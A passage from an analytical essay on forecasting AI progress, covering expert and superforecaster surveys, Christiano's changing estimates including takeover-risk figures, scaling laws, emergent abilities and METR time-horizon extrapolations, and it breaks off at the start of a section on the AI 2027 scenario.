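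The method of combining answers also affects the forecast, and a single date can hide deep disagreement. Grace's team fitted a probability curve to each person's replies, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2095, the average would stay at 50% from 2035 until 2095.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a late 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same as before, though they expected several near-term milestones sooner. The people who answered both times moved their date for human-level AI later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this change to mean much. At least for them, seeing faster progress on near-term milestones did not lead to an earlier forecast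 for human-level AI.

Grace's surveys also covered the possibility of an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching their level was 10% in all three surveys. The median estimate for thirty years after was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys. Only a few hundred people answered these questions in each survey.

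*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that the typical researcher did not expect a rapid explosion but took the possibility seriously. The answers were stable between 2016 and 2023, which might reflect a settled opinion. But people also tend to choose "about even" when they have no idea, and nothing that happened in those years tested what AI would do after reaching human level.

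### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly. If it asked different people each time, it would be hard to tell whether opinion had changed or only the sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in AI companies and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

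The panel answered its most recent published questions about general AI in April and May 2026. The institute's standard was a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected such a system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

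Those dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, and the overall probability does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because medians do not combine exactly, but it shows how much a headline date can depend on a condition.

The wording of an early LEAP question also led to a reporting error. The question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario had come true, but the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ because someone who is certain that AI progress will be moderate might still expect 25% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

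The panel's views have changed slowly compared with AI's progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts who took part both times raised their average forecast of AI's impact in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. In the spring survey, experts also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

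### Narrow milestones compared with events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of general AI in 2050, but many forecasts of narrower achievements have come due.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high school students, with problems that require original proofs. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had predicted this for 2035 and the median expert for 2030.

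In late 2025, LEAP asked experts about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of that section by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this meant five problems out of fifteen, so a little luck could change the score considerably.

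The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward, of which mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one or substantially helping to by 2027, 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. That may not have been the first of the problems that AI helped to solve. A post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a forum thread, relays an earlier account by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who said OpenAI researchers had told him about an AI proof concerning another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

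| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast date | Actual date | Forecast too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a top professional at Go | Rémi Coulom, a Go programmer, 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | 8 years |
| Writing a good high school essay | Grace's respondents, 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 | 3 years |
| Olympiad gold standard | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years |
| Olympiad gold standard | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years |
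| 33% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems | LEAP experts, 2025 | End of 2030 | About the start of 2026 | 5 years |
| Helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | LEAP experts, 2025 | About 2038 | 2026 | 12 years |

The 2038 date is where a straight line between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 crosses 50%. Coulom's forecast was one person's guess, given to *Wired*, and the others are medians.

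All six errors are in the same direction, but the table exaggerates the pattern. It includes only milestones that AI has reached, so it leaves out forecasts that were too optimistic about things AI still cannot do. Grace's 2016 respondents, for example, expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, and no robot could do so by then.

Panelists who gave low odds on the Millennium problems often thought that AI would need a new architecture, and one mathematician contrasted the Olympiad with problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution". Some reasons for low odds were unrelated to AI, such as a rule that no prize can be awarded until two years after publication. Panelists who gave high odds pointed to the Olympiad result and to rapid gains on mathematical benchmarks. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an even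 chance by 2030.

The exact terms of a question can decide whether a forecast counts as right. Eighteen forecasters gave a median date of August 2035 for a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The question requires the AI to work on its own and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that people and AI produced together would not satisfy it.

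### Experts and skilled forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid the table's selection problem by fixing the questions and deadlines in advance. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war, who made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

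Four of the results concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
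| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups did badly, but the experts did better than the superforecasters. The evidence favors the experts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios between the two columns, because the four results aren't independent. All four depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, and this assumption hurts their accuracy most when a field speeds up.

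Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but neither group beat either of two simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

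The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Forecasters may underestimate software, which can improve within months, and overestimate industrial equipment, which takes years to build, but two examples from climate technology are weak evidence for a general rule.

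*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), an older study, seemed to show that expertise makes no difference to forecasts of AI. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

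The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data contain no column for expertise. One column records whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

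| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who work on general AI are the most optimistic of these groups, but this doesn't show which group is right. Optimists may be more likely to enter the field, and those who know the most about a technology may also have the best reasons for optimism.

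The clustering remained after the correction, except among "others". An innocent explanation is that twenty years is long enough for a great deal of research and short enough to interest an audience. A more cynical one, which the forum post *AI timeline predictions* suggests, is that it is also long enough for people to forget the prediction. Published predictions may also be unrepresentative, since people who don't expect human-level AI for a century have less reason to say so. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them correctly did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

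Forecasters may also be biased by the hope that AI will save them from death. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that an important technology will arrive shortly before their own likely death. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found little support for this. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also judges that the effect is probably not substantial, and that selection of optimistic experts is a larger concern, since it could make the median date up to a few decades too early.

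### Paul Christiano's change of mind

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, has been giving numerical forecasts for years. His record shows how one well-informed person's judgment has responded to events.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (early 2022), Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also wrote that if he lost the bet, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

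Yudkowsky won. If we take the probabilities of an AI winning gold as exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84), because both had expected that result. Commenters thought a factor of two was far too much for a question each man had considered for a few hours, and Christiano largely agreed.

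By 2023, before the bet was settled, Christiano had shortened his timelines. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would collect most of a star's energy. He called these numbers "pretty made up" and said he had no good trend connecting the quality of language models to their ability to do research.

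Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Ten weeks later, in Patel's 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down.

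In Toronto the week before, he had given a still higher figure, calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). That estimate assumed development at full speed, whereas the 15% from September allowed for the possibility that people would slow it down, so the two are not directly comparable. The one-year estimates are more comparable, and they more than doubled.

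*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the board member's change of mind partly to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to a METR finding about Anthropic. Others, including the AI Futures Project, shortened their forecasts at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these changes but not their timing. He argues that much of the evidence had been public for months, and that people were correcting their earlier failure to react to it. He also worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

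Mowshowitz's criticism has some merit. Good forecasters sometimes change their estimates sharply, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the change, because they should already have adjusted for anything they can predict. Christiano's published estimates have shifted toward earlier and more dangerous AI each time, as have many of the panels' estimates. This suggests that Christiano and those panels underreacted to earlier evidence, although a few revisions by one person cannot establish that, and the next evidence could point the other way.

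His latest forecast will be hard to score. If a year passes without a takeover, a forecast of 1% will have done better than a forecast of 10%, but only by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The forecast of superintelligence is easier to test, but it applies only if developers don't slow down.

### From near milestones to later stages

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold distinctly different views on these risks from the least accurate quarter. This was disappointing because the tournament was partly designed to identify the people who predicted the recent past best and ask them about an intelligence explosion.

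Nobody can yet settle the disagreement about later stages by deferring to the participants with the best records, because they disagree too. The result doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over, since participants differed only modestly in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

The record is more useful for correcting forecast dates than for choosing which forecasters to trust. Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly expected software milestones too late, so a 2050 median for general AI from a similar panel is more likely to be too late than too early. The size of the correction is a matter of judgment. The smaller errors in the table were a few years, and general AI also requires reliability across thousands of kinds of work, which mathematics and programming contests don't measure.

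The correction is much less useful for predicting the speed of takeoff. Christiano said that an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff to 50%, because an early win would suggest that progress depends on how much engineering effort people put into a problem rather than on smooth growth in model size. But he warned that the bet would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence", since few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was no trend to break. An early gold medal is compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a long period in which AI excels at tasks whose results a computer can check.

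One tournament question may soon test forecasts about general AI itself. The question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, on a question much closer to the later stages than any settled so far.

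## Extrapolating measured AI capability

Kurzweil's hardware curves tracked the computing power available to AI, and the surveys relied on people's judgment about what AI would do with it. Since 2020, researchers have also been able to extend curves of AI performance itself. One kind shows how well a model predicts text, and another, which METR introduced in 2025, shows the length of the tasks an AI can complete.

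### Scaling laws

A language model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 10 for the first model and 5 for the second.

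Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of compute, as long as a shortage of one doesn't hold back the others. For compute, the formula is

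L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The exponents for model size and data are 0.076 and 0.095.

Suppose a developer has finished training runs using 1 and 10 units of compute, with losses of 2.66 and 2.37, and wants to predict the loss of a 1,000-unit run. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Going from 10 to 1,000 units takes two tenfold increases, so the loss should be 2.37 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 1.88. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from 7% in the smallest run to 15% in the largest. At this rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

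The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero and no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives a version with a floor, L∞, below which the loss cannot fall:

L = L∞ + a / C^α

It treats scaling laws as local fits to data, since the slope can differ from one range to another. The loss floor makes little difference to a short extrapolation but more to a long one. With a floor of 1.5, a curve through the same two small runs would predict a loss of 1.99 instead of 1.88 at 1,000 units, and 1.71 instead of 1.33 at a million.

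OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss using a curve that levels off at a minimum loss. According to its 2023 technical report, it fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began. It measured the loss on company code that the model had not seen in training. The final loss was very close to the prediction, which is impressive for such a large extrapolation.

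### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A model's capabilities matter more to most people than its loss, but they are harder to predict. OpenAI also made a good forecast of GPT-4's success rate on a subset of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the "GPT-4 Technical Report" acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test of judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

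*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper calls these abilities emergent. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

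Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in measured ability often come from the scoring. If a problem has a ten-digit answer and earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will solve it about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 3% at 70% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The score seems to jump although the underlying skill has improved steadily. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored such tasks with partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

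This explains many of the jumps well, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. Someone who uses an AI to do sums needs the whole answer to be right, so the jump in usefulness is real. To predict it, a forecaster has to choose the right smooth measure in advance and know how it converts into success on the full task. That is easy for ten-digit answers but much harder for a research project, where nobody knows how many separate steps have to go right.

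### What text prediction misses

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onward, hoping that AI companies would agree on limits based partly on such figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so these figures are not comparable with those for web text above.

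A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. A reader could not tell from those percentages that a chatbot had given way to a program that can do original mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

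Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not measure any of the improvement from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output, such as code that passes its tests.

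oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of these models but scored well below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that a developer can shift its loss figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Because each company tests on its own code, outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves.

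In practice, the loss curve has left out large gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A forecaster who followed only that curve would have expected a long stall, but in those years reasoning models arrived and AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Some of the flat stretch may be a measurement artifact, since OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during that time and tested them on a fairly small sample.

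In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of the total improvement a forecaster would miss by predicting only pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, ability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would account for only about half of the progress.

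### METR's time horizon

A time horizon measures the finished model, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. These five show the range:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
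| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a script to do it |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The people it hired had about five years of relevant experience on average.
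2. The AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With t as the time a person takes and h as the time horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

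When a task's length t equals the model's 50% horizon h, the chance of success is one half. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 1, so the chance of success is roughly h / (h + t). By that formula, the model would succeed at about a third of two-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour tasks.

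The length of a task was a good predictor of its difficulty for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But two tasks that take a person an hour could differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the curve predicts the overall success rate on a set of tasks much better than success on any one of them.

Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249). For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about 104 days, but there were few of them, so the difference could have been noise.

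### From 27 hours to a working month

METR's November 20, 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025, it would have reached only about 7 hours by November 2026.

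A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours, so it is about 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in a little over 9 months, around September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until late spring 2028.

Both dates are earlier than the original forecast. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend and got an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031 for a one-month horizon. They also extended only the 2024–2025 trend, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. They had less confidence in the second forecast because it used just six models, but it now looks like the better one.

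Scenario models such as AI 2027 use extrapolations like these to date the automation of AI research. An AI with a one-month horizon would succeed at half of the month-long tasks in a software test. If β stayed near 1, the same AI would have an 80% horizon of about 42 hours and a 99% horizon of under two hours, so it could still need close supervision on work where a single mistake is serious. But an AI with a 27-hour horizon would already succeed at about one in seven month-long tasks, which may be useful if someone can easily tell the successes from the failures.

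### When the tasks run out

Most AI tests have a short useful life. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions released in 2020. GPT-2 scored 32%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%, and two years later GPT-4.1 scored 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores above roughly 93% are almost impossible without cheating. Extending the early curve would have led a forecaster to predict a score above 100%, while looking only at the last few points would have led them to conclude that AI had stopped improving.

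Time horizons also run into this problem, although they were meant to avoid it by letting METR add longer tasks and keep the same scale. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report. Once an AI completes nearly all of them, the data hardly limit how long tasks might have to be before its success rate falls to 50%.

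In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative.

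The November figure of 27 hours is close to the median that Cotra had abandoned. But METR measured it on the new, harder tasks, and the same models might have scored well above 27 hours on the old ones, which were the only tasks that existed in January. Whether the January forecast was accurate or far too low depends on which set of tasks we use to judge it.

Longer tasks are also expensive to time. If METR had two people attempt each of 50 month-long tasks, the work would take 16,700 hours. That is more than eight years of work for one person and over six times all the human testing behind the March 2025 paper. At about $144 an hour, the engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues used for comparison, it would cost $2.4 million. Because the horizon is doubling every few months, the new tasks might become too easy for AI soon after people had finished timing them.

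METR can estimate the human times instead, as it did for 21 of its original tasks, but this makes the results less reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast for the one-month horizon by about four months. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the trend look slower.

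### Changes of slope

An error in the slope of the trend shifts a forecast more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of a month. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

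Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had already sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizon. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola like von Foerster's, to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the later part. Two straight lines described the speed-up best, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

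Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. Extended far enough, the curves differ enormously, because some settle into a new steady rate while the hyperbola goes to infinity. A few years of data are not yet enough to determine which is right.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that kind of problem. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change might have gone unnoticed.

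A change in slope can also come from the measuring scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and its contemporaries had horizons in this easier range, which probably made progress around 2023 look faster than it was. This can't explain the recent acceleration, which happened at horizons longer than 30 minutes.

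Nobody knows how long the new rate will last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act over many steps might have provided a one-time gain, after which progress would slow, and they expected limits on compute to slow it somewhat too. But they also thought that once horizons reached tens of hours, AI would take over a substantial part of AI research and speed up later progress. Public models have now reached horizons of that length, and METR looked for such a speedup inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

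### Work that is hard to score

A program could score every task in the March 2025 set. This makes testing practical but excludes much ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals, limited resources, and a situation that changes during the work. Their longer tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

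Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But the messier half of the tasks improved just as fast as the tidier half, which suggests that messiness delays success without slowing the trend. This supports forecasts about moderately messy tasks, but it is weaker evidence about research, which is messier than anything in the sample.

METR's newer tests include some work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to assess, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like choosing what to research than fixing a bug is, so a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may be weak evidence of when AI can run a research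 program by itself.

Tests on workplace tasks give similar reason for caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on real tasks from its own office met the standard expected of an employee, including two that had the highest scores on Epoch's index of overall ability.

Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference. When METR tried five problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. For employees who know a project well, the relevant horizon might therefore be between a fifth and an eighteenth of the published 27 hours, or about five hours to an hour and a half.

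*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far larger. Naam used scores on Epoch's index to extrapolate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. He compared this with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from comparing the best models anywhere with the ones each company was using. When Naam matched the models, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The extrapolation also looks too high by METR's standard, since METR's 27 hours in November was a 50% horizon, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 7 hours with β near 1. That is still more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

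Naam considers the objection that some of the staff's requests were impossible. If 15% were, an AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with β near 1 its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long. Something else, such as vague instructions or missing context, would have to explain the remaining factor of about eight.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the test by a year and a half at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but the gap is the most useful number to watch, because a widening lag would put automated AI research much later than a constant one.

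### Abilities without a trend

Even a perfect curve for existing tasks would not predict when general AI will arrive. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, at least half the time, would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if such an AI ever arrives, the time-horizon trend must eventually become faster than exponential and reach infinity on that date. An infinite time horizon would mean that longer tasks no longer cause more failures than shorter ones, not that the AI has unlimited intelligence.

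A forecaster has to choose as the threshold a finite time horizon, such as a month or a year, and argue that an AI with that horizon could do the job in question. The curve gives a date for reaching that horizon, but it doesn't support the argument, which depends on how much of the job resembles the tasks in the test.

The scale also has an upper limit. METR had at least one person complete every task in its original set to confirm that each was possible. A task that no person can do has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on the chart, and superintelligence would consist largely of the ability to do such tasks. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had gone unproven since 1859, so nobody could have timed a skilled person proving it before AI helped to prove it.

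## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used METR's trend to help estimate when AI would take over the coding in AI research, then forecast each later stage. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, has superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo and colleagues also published the calculations behind the dates, which makes *AI 2027* the most detailed recent forecast of the stages.

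In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario that predicted models that reason step by step and export controls on AI chips. OpenAI later hired him. *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

The 2027 in the title was the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were later. This is because the event could happen at most two years before 2027, but could happen decades after it.

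### The four milestones

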